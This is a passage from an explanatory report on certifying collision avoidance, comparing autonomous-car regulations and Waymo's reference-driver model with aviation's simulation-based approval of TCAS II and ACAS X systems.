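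Other parts of the regulation require the car to allow for people who break the law. Before changing lanes, a car that detects nobody behind it must assume that a vehicle is just beyond its sensors' range, travelling at 30 km/h over the speed limit (up to 160 km/h). It may change lanes only if that vehicle would not have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared.

The pedestrian test is less demanding. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid someone who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. This applies only if the car would otherwise hit them within 20 centimetres of its centre line. The woman who turned back walked slowly enough to qualify, but the test does not include a change of direction, so a car could pass it by predicting that everyone keeps walking in the same direction.

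### The competent and careful driver

Regulation 157 offers two simulated drivers as guidance for deciding which collisions a car should prevent. A collision counts as preventable if the simulated driver avoids it.

| | First reference driver | Second reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a response | The other vehicle strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane | The other vehicle is on course to move in ahead, and the gap is shorter than a calculated safe distance |
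| Delay before braking | 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, then 0.75 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Braking | Builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and 6 m/s² in an emergency |

The first driver can do better or worse than the formula, depending on how the other vehicle moves. If that vehicle drifts across at 1 metre per second, again with a closing speed of 10, the driver starts braking about 0.4 seconds after the measuring point and needs a time to collision of about 1.4 seconds there to avoid a crash. The formula requires the car to avoid a crash whenever that time is above 1.18 seconds, so the car has to do slightly better than this driver could. If the vehicle drifts at half that speed, the driver has more warning, brakes before the measuring point and needs only about 0.7 seconds. The formula's threshold is still 1.18 seconds, so a car that met only the formula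 could hit a slowly drifting vehicle that a careful human would have avoided.

The second driver anticipates trouble. If it is travelling at 25 metres per second and someone moves in ahead at 15, it starts to brake gently once the gap falls below about 85 metres. Its braking reaches 4 metres per second squared at 57 metres and, if it has still not slowed, 6 metres per second squared at about 16 metres. It defines a safe distance much as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does, and its software is public, so anyone can check which collisions it avoids.

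Both drivers always pay attention, unlike many of the people in crash-rate comparisons. A car could therefore crash less often than human drivers do and still fail where a competent and careful driver would succeed, such as at a stopped school bus.

Regulation 185 applies the same standard to city streets but leaves companies to work out what it means. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance under which manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard. They may use a simulated driver, a description of good driving behaviour or both, and the guidance treats no approach as better by default. This flexibility is sensible for situations that no existing model covers, but it lets a company choose the driver its own car must match.

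### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo built a model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), of a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The model's response time varies because people respond faster to a sudden, obvious danger than to one that develops slowly. Waymo's researchers estimated from recorded crashes and near-crashes when the first sign of trouble appeared and when an attentive driver could no longer have expected things to turn out normally. The longer the interval between the two, the later the model responds. It then brakes or steers about as hard as people do.

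In 2022 the researchers tested the NIEON model on fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They reconstructed 16 conflicts that another road user had started, then replaced the responding driver first with NIEON and then with Waymo's software.

| Simulated driver | Crashes avoided | Reduction in serious injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 84% |
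| Waymo's software | 12 of 16 (75%) | 93% |

An attentive human would probably have prevented most of these deaths, so NIEON is a demanding standard. The evidence that Waymo's software beats it is weaker, because a difference of two crashes could easily be chance. The software tested is also several years out of date.

Newer evidence is mostly about the car rather than the NIEON model. Waymo's crash record on public roads is far larger than 16 simulations, but it is used to compare the cars with ordinary drivers, so it cannot show whether NIEON responds as a real attentive driver would. Testing that requires recordings of attentive people in conflicts that the model's designers did not use. Suitable recordings exist from SHRP2, an American study of instrumented cars that captured 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a European Commission presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

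In the Santa Monica collision, the robotaxi's impact speed was lower than the one Waymo calculated for an attentive driver. Braking equally hard but about a quarter of a second later would account for the difference, so a small error in the model's response time could remove much of the car's advantage.

A more basic objection is that the comparison gives the simulated driver the robotaxi's speed and position at the start of the conflict and tests only what happens next. It therefore cannot show whether the car should have approached the school more slowly, which NHTSA is investigating. The second UN driver model is better in this respect because it slows down before an emergency, though it was designed for motorways.

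Waymo also chose the model, the crashes and how to score them. It has the best data for the job, and other researchers can criticise its method because it is published. But they cannot fully repeat the comparison without Waymo's driving software. A regulator could keep Waymo's method and remove most of the conflict of interest by choosing the crashes itself, fixing the reference driver in advance and having an independent laboratory run the simulations.

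### What a safety case must show about the unknown

Two standards deal with situations that nobody has thought of, where a simulated driver is no help.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. Uber's software in Tempe is an example, because it worked as designed but the design was dangerous. The standard sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. If no engineer has considered a pedestrian who turns back, and the car would hit her, the situation is unknown and hazardous. Once a test or an incident reveals it, engineers can make it safe. The company must look for unknown hazards and provide evidence that the risk from those it has not found is acceptably low.

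UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. Koopman, whose criticisms of Cruise appear above, led the drafting. The standard contains long lists of hazards that a company has to address or justify leaving out. It requires an independent assessment but no driving test. Under the standard, the company should also measure whether its claims remain true after launch.

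Suppose a company claims that its car will not hit pedestrians who turn back, based on simulations that assume they retreat at no more than 2 metres per second. The company should then record how fast real pedestrians retreat near its cars. If one retreats at 3 metres per second, the evidence no longer supports the claim, even if the car stopped in time, and the company has to re-examine its argument before anyone gets hurt.

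It is harder to provide evidence about behaviour that has never appeared. One method comes from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If a fleet has recorded N surprising encounters, and n of them are of a kind that has appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ n ÷ N.

If a fleet has recorded 10,000 surprises and 40 were one-offs (kinds seen only once), the chance that the next surprise is a new kind is 0.4%. At 1,000 surprises a day, the fleet should expect about four new kinds daily, which is a poor basis for claiming that few unknowns remain. If only two of the 10,000 had been one-offs, it should expect a new kind about every five days.

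The estimate depends on how engineers define a "kind". If they file every retreat, stumble and sudden sprint under "pedestrian changes speed", the one-offs disappear from the count without the car becoming any safer. The method also assumes that future surprises will come from the same source as past ones, which stops being true when the company enters a new city or people learn that they can stop its cars with traffic cones. A new kind of surprise may be harmless or deadly, so the company still has to argue about the consequences.

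Fixing surprises one at a time may also achieve little. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of odd behaviour, and a car meets each one once in a billion miles. It would then meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. If engineers test and fix the car's response to a thousand of them, 99% of the encounters remain. Koopman calls this large collection of rare events a heavy tail. A general ability, such as slowing down when a forecast starts to fail, could help with many kinds at once, including some that nobody has listed.

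### Can tests cover behaviour nobody has listed?

Tests can cover much unlisted behaviour if they vary how people move, regardless of why. Suppose a woman starts to cross a road and then turns back. The tester can vary her starting position, her walking speed, when she turns, how fast she retreats and the speed of the car. The same runs apply whether she turns back because she notices a speeding van or because she has dropped her keys, so the tester doesn't need to think of either reason. Twenty values for each of the five variables make 3.2 million combinations, which a thousand processors can finish in under an hour if each simulation takes a second.

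Testers can also let a program search for human movements that make the car crash. The limits on human movement that developers should consider under IEEE 2846 would rule out impossible movements. But the search will still find many collisions that no driver could avoid, such as when someone sprints out two metres ahead of the car. Testers can separate these from avoidable collisions by comparing the car with a reference driver. Regulation 157 uses this method for cut-ins, sudden braking and vehicles that swerve aside to reveal an obstacle. Regulators could extend it to pedestrians if they agreed on how a careful driver behaves around them.

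If testers draw new combinations for each approval and keep them secret until the test, a company also cannot tune its car to a published list. Morrison's aim of certainty could then be only partly met, because manufacturers could know the range of movements and the pass mark in advance, but not the exact tests.

Varying the speed of a simulated officer's raised hand by ten per cent does not show whether the car recognises it as a signal to stop. A simulator that gives the software perfect information about each object would also miss classification failures like the one in Tempe. Testers therefore also need track and road tests, which they can repeat far fewer times. The European Commission has proposed judging test coverage by operating environment, driving skill, type of scenario and traffic rules together, with a footnote stating that none of these is enough by itself, according to GlobalAutoRegs'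 *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

Some behaviour will appear only after launch, so Regulation 185 requires companies to keep monitoring their cars and report what they find. Near misses should give the earliest warning, if software can pick them out. In the Commission's analysis of the SHRP2 recordings, a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. Time to collision did so 83% of the time. Those scores are good enough to choose recordings for an engineer to watch, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would be false. American regulators would see even less, because federal crash reports leave out near misses.

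## How is an aircraft's avoidance of other aircraft certified?

Aviation authorities, like road authorities, have to approve avoidance systems before there is a crash record to judge them by, so they rely heavily on simulation. For the larger systems, the industry standard specifies the decision software, so different manufacturers' versions should give the same advisory in the same situation.

### From standard to approval

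RTCA in the United States and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publish minimum operational performance standards, which set out what a type of aircraft equipment must do. The TCAS II standard defines its rules in 744 pages, according to Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*. The ACAS Xa standard gives 362 algorithms in code, and RTCA supplies the 80-megabyte lookup tables that the software uses to choose advisories. ACAS Xu, for larger drones, has 582 algorithms and 5 gigabytes of tables.

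The FAA adopts these standards, which are not themselves law, by issuing technical standard orders. Each order names the standard that a type of equipment must meet. A manufacturer that shows its equipment complies receives authorisation to produce it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues European technical standard orders in the same way. The authorisation covers only the equipment, so fitting it to a particular aircraft needs a separate approval. Even a good advisory could be useless, for example, if the aircraft climbs too slowly to follow it.

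RTCA has also updated DO-365, the main detect and avoid standard, and its companion standard for airborne radar. The radar standard now includes a class with shorter delays, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA updates UAS DAA safety standards*.

Smaller drones have a more flexible route. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), the current edition of F3442, covers drones up to 25 feet (8 metres) across that fly slower than 100 knots in lower-risk airspace. It limits how often avoidance may fail but leaves the design to the developer. A developer can use the standard to argue that a drone satisfies the "see and avoid" rule, and the aviation authority decides whether to accept the argument. ASTM does not intend the standard for technical standard orders.

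### Simulating billions of flight hours

An encounter model generates the close encounters on which engineers test these systems. It is usually a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables fitted to radar recordings. The software might first sample an altitude, then a climb rate that is realistic at that altitude, and then speeds and turns. It places the two aircraft so that they come close about a minute later. One American model used 5.8 million encounters that 180 radars recorded over 90 days, as Stroeve reports in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023).

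The model skips the uneventful parts of flights, so a simulation can cover a very large number of flight hours. EUROCONTROL's *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022) used encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. At the European rate of roughly one advisory every 7,200 hours, those hours would produce about four million advisories.

The simulations count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) because real collisions are too rare and the software usually treats each aircraft as a single point. An NMAC occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, trace these limits to a 1983 safety study of TCAS, in which engineers based them mainly on the size of the airliners that would carry the system. NMACs are usually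 assumed to be at least ten times as common as collisions. The limits are far too wide for two small drones, so ASTM's standard includes a smaller version, but it does not yet set a limit on how often drones may breach it.

The risk ratio compares NMACs with and without the avoidance system. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 simulated encounters end in an NMAC when nobody takes avoiding action. With the system on, 150 of those still do, and its advisories cause 30 new NMACs in encounters that would have been safe. The risk ratio is

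(150 + 30) ÷ 2,000 = 0.09,

so the system removes 91% of the risk.

The risk ratio depends on the mix of encounters. Suppose a drone's system has a risk ratio of 0.02 when the other aircraft flies straight and 0.4 when it turns late. If late turns account for 5% of the NMACs that would happen without the system, the overall ratio is 0.039. If they account for 20%, the same drone's ratio is 0.096. NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024) therefore concludes that each combination of sensor, drone and airspace needs its own assessment. In ASTM's (2026) guide to demonstrating compliance, flight tests check the models, and simulations then produce the risk ratios.

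### How good does a small drone have to be?

For encounters with non-cooperative aircraft, ASTM's F3442 standard allows a risk ratio of up to 0.3 for NMACs and 0.5 for failing to stay well clear. These figures come from ASSURE's *A65* (2024), an FAA-funded university study that cites the 2023 edition. They may change, because ASTM began revising the current edition, F3442-25 (2025), in July 2025. The revision will reconsider the risk ratios and explain how to apply new, probabilistic definitions of both failures.

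A system that lets through three in ten near mid-air collisions is judged against pilots looking out of the window. ASSURE's researchers put eye-tracking glasses on student pilots in Mississippi and flew other aircraft near them without telling them the purpose of the test. They added results from an earlier project, for a total of 137 pilots, and used the data to simulate thousands of encounters between two crewed aircraft. The resulting risk ratios were in line with ASTM's limits at most of the levels of attentiveness they tried. The researchers compared a drone with two pilots looking out for each other because the crew of an aeroplane usually can't see a small drone, so the drone has to do the looking out for both aircraft.

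The choice of pilots probably makes this benchmark lenient. The study found that less experienced pilots searched a narrower part of the sky, and most airspace users have more experience than students. The risk ratio also doesn't measure how often encounters happen. Ten times as many drone flights in the same airspace would mean about ten times as many NMACs at the same ratio. To account for this, ASTM's standard assumes that a drone meets a crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average, and ASSURE warns that its own simulations may need updating as drone traffic grows.

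### The assumed pilot

Simulations of TCAS II and ACAS Xa also need a model of the crew. They usually use the standard pilot model described earlier, which responds to a first advisory after 5 seconds. In the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of this model, the pilot responds to later advisories after 2.5 seconds and accelerates harder, at 0.35 *g*, if the advisory reverses or strengthens.

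To allow for crews who ignore advisories, validation studies usually run every encounter twice, once with both crews responding and once with only one. They then average the two results:

P(NMAC) = R × P(both respond) + (1 − R) × P(one responds),

where R is the assumed response rate. Suppose 0.3% of dangerous encounters still end in an NMAC when both crews respond, and 3% do when one responds. If R is 90%, the formula gives 0.57%. But if each crew independently has a 10% chance of ignoring the advisory, neither responds in 1% of encounters, and all of those end in an NMAC. Counting every combination gives

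0.81 × 0.3% + 0.18 × 3% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.8%,

about three times as much.

Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, replaced this averaging with simulated crews whose behaviour varied from run to run. He generated sets of 50,000 encounters and ran each one 20 times with random sensor errors and pilot behaviour. Both aircraft carried the same system, either TCAS II or a development version of ACAS Xa. The table covers encounters that would all have ended in an NMAC without a system, and shows how many still did with one. The ranges cover both systems and four types of encounter, from straight flight to turns combined with altitude changes.

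| Simulated crews | Encounters still ending in an NMAC |
|---|---|
| Standard pilots | 0% to 0.39% |
| 10% ignore the first advisory but usually follow a later one | 0.12% to 0.95% |
| 10% ignore every advisory | 1.03% to 2.11% |

Whether both crews responded to their advisories usually mattered much more than which system they used. In encounters with altitude changes, ACAS Xa left 11% to 13% fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than TCAS II when pilots responded in the standard way. When one crew stopped responding, NMACs became about 9 to 12 times as common with either system. ACAS Xa had a large advantage when aircraft turned without changing altitude, with about one NMAC in 20,000 encounters compared with one in 500 for TCAS II, but that advantage almost disappeared when one crew ignored its advisories.

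A crew that responds late to an advisory can be worse than one that doesn't respond at all. In one simulated encounter with ACAS Xa, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart when both crews behaved like the standard pilot and 450 feet apart when one crew did nothing. When that crew responded late, its aircraft began to follow the first advisory just as the software reversed it, resulting in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

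Estimates of the non-response rate vary, so it is hard to say whether 10% is realistic. Stroeve cites a survey of 3,800 pilots that implied about 11%, and American radar data from around 20 large airports that implied 38%. The European recordings described earlier give 10% under the less strict of that study's two methods. Some of the crews that did not respond were probably in little danger, since the most common reason pilots gave in the survey was that they could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it.

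Stroeve also drew speeds, turns and climbs evenly from fixed ranges, so his encounters are not a realistic sample of air traffic. His results are therefore better evidence of which factors matter than of how much risk passengers face. EUROCONTROL's validation used realistic encounters and, by Stroeve's account, found that ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS II when crews followed advisories and 47% safer when one crew did not. But the validation used the simpler treatment of pilots.

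### Why small errors do not stay small

Conventional studies also simplify altitude errors. They simulate an encounter with perfect instruments, measure the vertical gap, and calculate the chance that altimeter errors would have reduced it to less than 100 feet. In Stroeve's encounters, the combined error of two altimeters had a standard deviation of about 76 feet, so a gap of several hundred feet looks safe.

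But the error can also change the advisory, and no correction to the final gap can account for that. In one encounter where only one crew responded, ACAS Xa first advised that crew to keep descending and then to climb, and the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart. With slightly different sensor readings, the software advised the same crew to descend faster, and the result was an NMAC.

When Stroeve included altitude errors in the simulation, the estimated number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) rose by 6% to 8% for TCAS II and by 10% to 63% for ACAS Xa, except in straight flight, where there were almost none. The 63% increase was in the turning encounters in which ACAS Xa left very few NMACs, so the absolute increase in risk was small. Even so, the conventional method underestimated the risk more for ACAS Xa, the newer system, which biases the comparison in its favor.

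### Two drones that follow the guidance exactly

Remote pilots are harder to model than airline crews because they choose their own manoeuvres. In *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) found that response time can determine whether two drones that strictly follow ACAS Xu's guidance get stuck in a livelock, the weaving cycle described earlier.

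In one simulated encounter, two drones on courses 45 degrees apart were still blocking each other when the run ended, five minutes after they should have met. Together they had flown an extra 16 km horizontally. Their pilots took 4.5 seconds to respond to updated guidance. When the researchers lengthened that delay to 14.5 seconds, the drones got past each other. They also got past each other in seven out of ten runs that kept the 4.5-second delay but added sensor errors.

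Across the 72 encounters without sensor errors, up to 17% of runs still had active guidance more than two minutes after the drones should have passed, depending on how the pilots responded. This never happened when pilots only climbed or descended. Quick responses still made the drones safer overall. When pilots followed the guidance both horizontally and vertically, the drones failed to stay well clear in 2.8% of encounters with the short delay and 9.7% with the long one.

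Human pilots would probably break out of the cycle, but an autopilot that follows the guidance literally might not. In Stroeve's separate simulations, shortening the delay did not free a drone stuck beside another at the same 45-degree angle. A certification test that assumes a human will respond sensibly would therefore miss a problem that appears when the operator automates the response.

### Proofs and counterexamples

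A mathematical proof can cover every possible encounter within its assumptions, while even billions of simulated flight hours sample only some of them. In 2015 Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues applied a theorem prover to ACAS X while it was still in development. For each advisory, they described the positions and speeds from which following it would prevent an NMAC, and proved the description correct. They assumed that the other aircraft would fly straight at a steady speed and that the pilot would respond as instructed. They then compared these safe regions with the advisories in the actual ACAS X tables.

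In a simplified example, two aircraft are flying level and will meet in 20 seconds. A standard pilot who follows an advisory to climb gains about 340 feet by then. The climb is safe if the other aircraft is less than about 240 feet above, because at least 100 feet will remain between them. A table entry with a climb advisory for an aircraft 300 feet above would be a counterexample, because the two would pass about 40 feet apart instead of the 300 feet if the pilot had done nothing.

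The real comparison also found counterexamples. In *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay*, Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues summarise them as encounter geometries in which the software's advice could cause a near mid-air collision or fail to prevent one. Finding them during development was useful because designers could still change the tables. But the proofs assume that the pilot follows the instructions, so they do not reduce the largest risk in Stroeve's simulations.

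### Testing a table on the model that shaped it

ACAS X's designers calculate the tables from a model of pilots and aircraft, simulate the result, adjust the penalties and repeat. After many rounds, the tables may be tuned to the simulation's simplifications as well as to the real problem. In the 2011 tests described earlier, software designed for pilots with a fixed response did much worse when pilots might ignore a changed advisory. A final test that used only fixed-response pilots would not have shown this.

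Stroeve's results are consistent with such tuning. When he let pilots' timing and acceleration vary but had them follow every advisory, NMACs in encounters with turns or altitude changes rose by 13% to 30% for TCAS II and by 34% to 600% for ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa still had fewer NMACs in most types of encounter. He suggests that excessive tuning may explain why ACAS Xa is more sensitive to errors, but has not tested this by building tables differently.

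An approval test therefore needs models that the designers did not use for tuning. Aviation already does this in part, since EUROCONTROL tested ACAS Xa on an encounter model built from European radar data. But EUROCONTROL kept the standard model of pilot response and the usual correction for altitude errors, so it did not test those assumptions. Outsiders also cannot fully examine the tuning, because the published standards leave out the model and penalties used to compute the tables.

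Better tests would not take much computing time. Stroeve's computer simulated 50,000 encounters in 10 minutes for TCAS II and 20 minutes for ACAS Xa. Repeating each encounter 20 times with random errors took between three and seven hours.

### Learned components

Neural networks make independent testing more important. Researchers have trained them to imitate early ACAS Xu tables, which saves a lot of memory. A table has a finite number of entries to check, but a network's output can change sharply between two inputs that testers have tried.

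In its March 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to keep training data separate from test data. According to Stroeve, the guidance mostly concerns supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. ACAS X's tables come from an optimisation method closer to reinforcement learning, so he argues that certifying such systems requires additional methods. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, covering machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The proposed rules do not yet cover the harder case of a drone whose network chooses and flies an avoidance manoeuvre by itself.

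The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety proposes starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience. It separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue learning in flight. A collision avoidance network of the first kind would be easier to approve, because the aircraft would carry the same version that the authority had tested.

### What could road regulators borrow?

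Road regulators have no equivalent of aviation's shared encounter models. If they built one from recorded traffic, they could test every company's vehicles against the same range of pedestrians who turn back, and compare the results. Regulation 157 does something similar for cut-ins, but uses a formula instead of a large sample of realistic behaviour. A common model would also let a regulator vary its assumptions about human behaviour, as Stroeve does with pilots.

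The method transfers only partly to cars, because streets are harder to describe. A few numbers for position, speed, turn and climb capture most of an encounter between two aircraft. An encounter in a street may also depend on a parked van, a traffic light and where a pedestrian is looking. Aircraft transponders report identity and altitude, but a car has to recognise what it detects, which Uber's software failed to do in Tempe.

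The risk ratio also needs adapting for cars. Most aircraft would miss each other even with no avoidance system, so flying without one is a sensible baseline. But a car that ignored everyone around it would crash almost immediately, so nearly any driving software would look excellent by comparison. A careful reference driver is a better baseline.

The biggest difference between aircraft and cars is that aircraft manufacturers implement common software that changes slowly, while each car company writes its own and updates it often. An authority can take years to validate one version of ACAS Xa for the whole industry. For cars, it would have to automate much of the testing and repeat it for each company's important updates.
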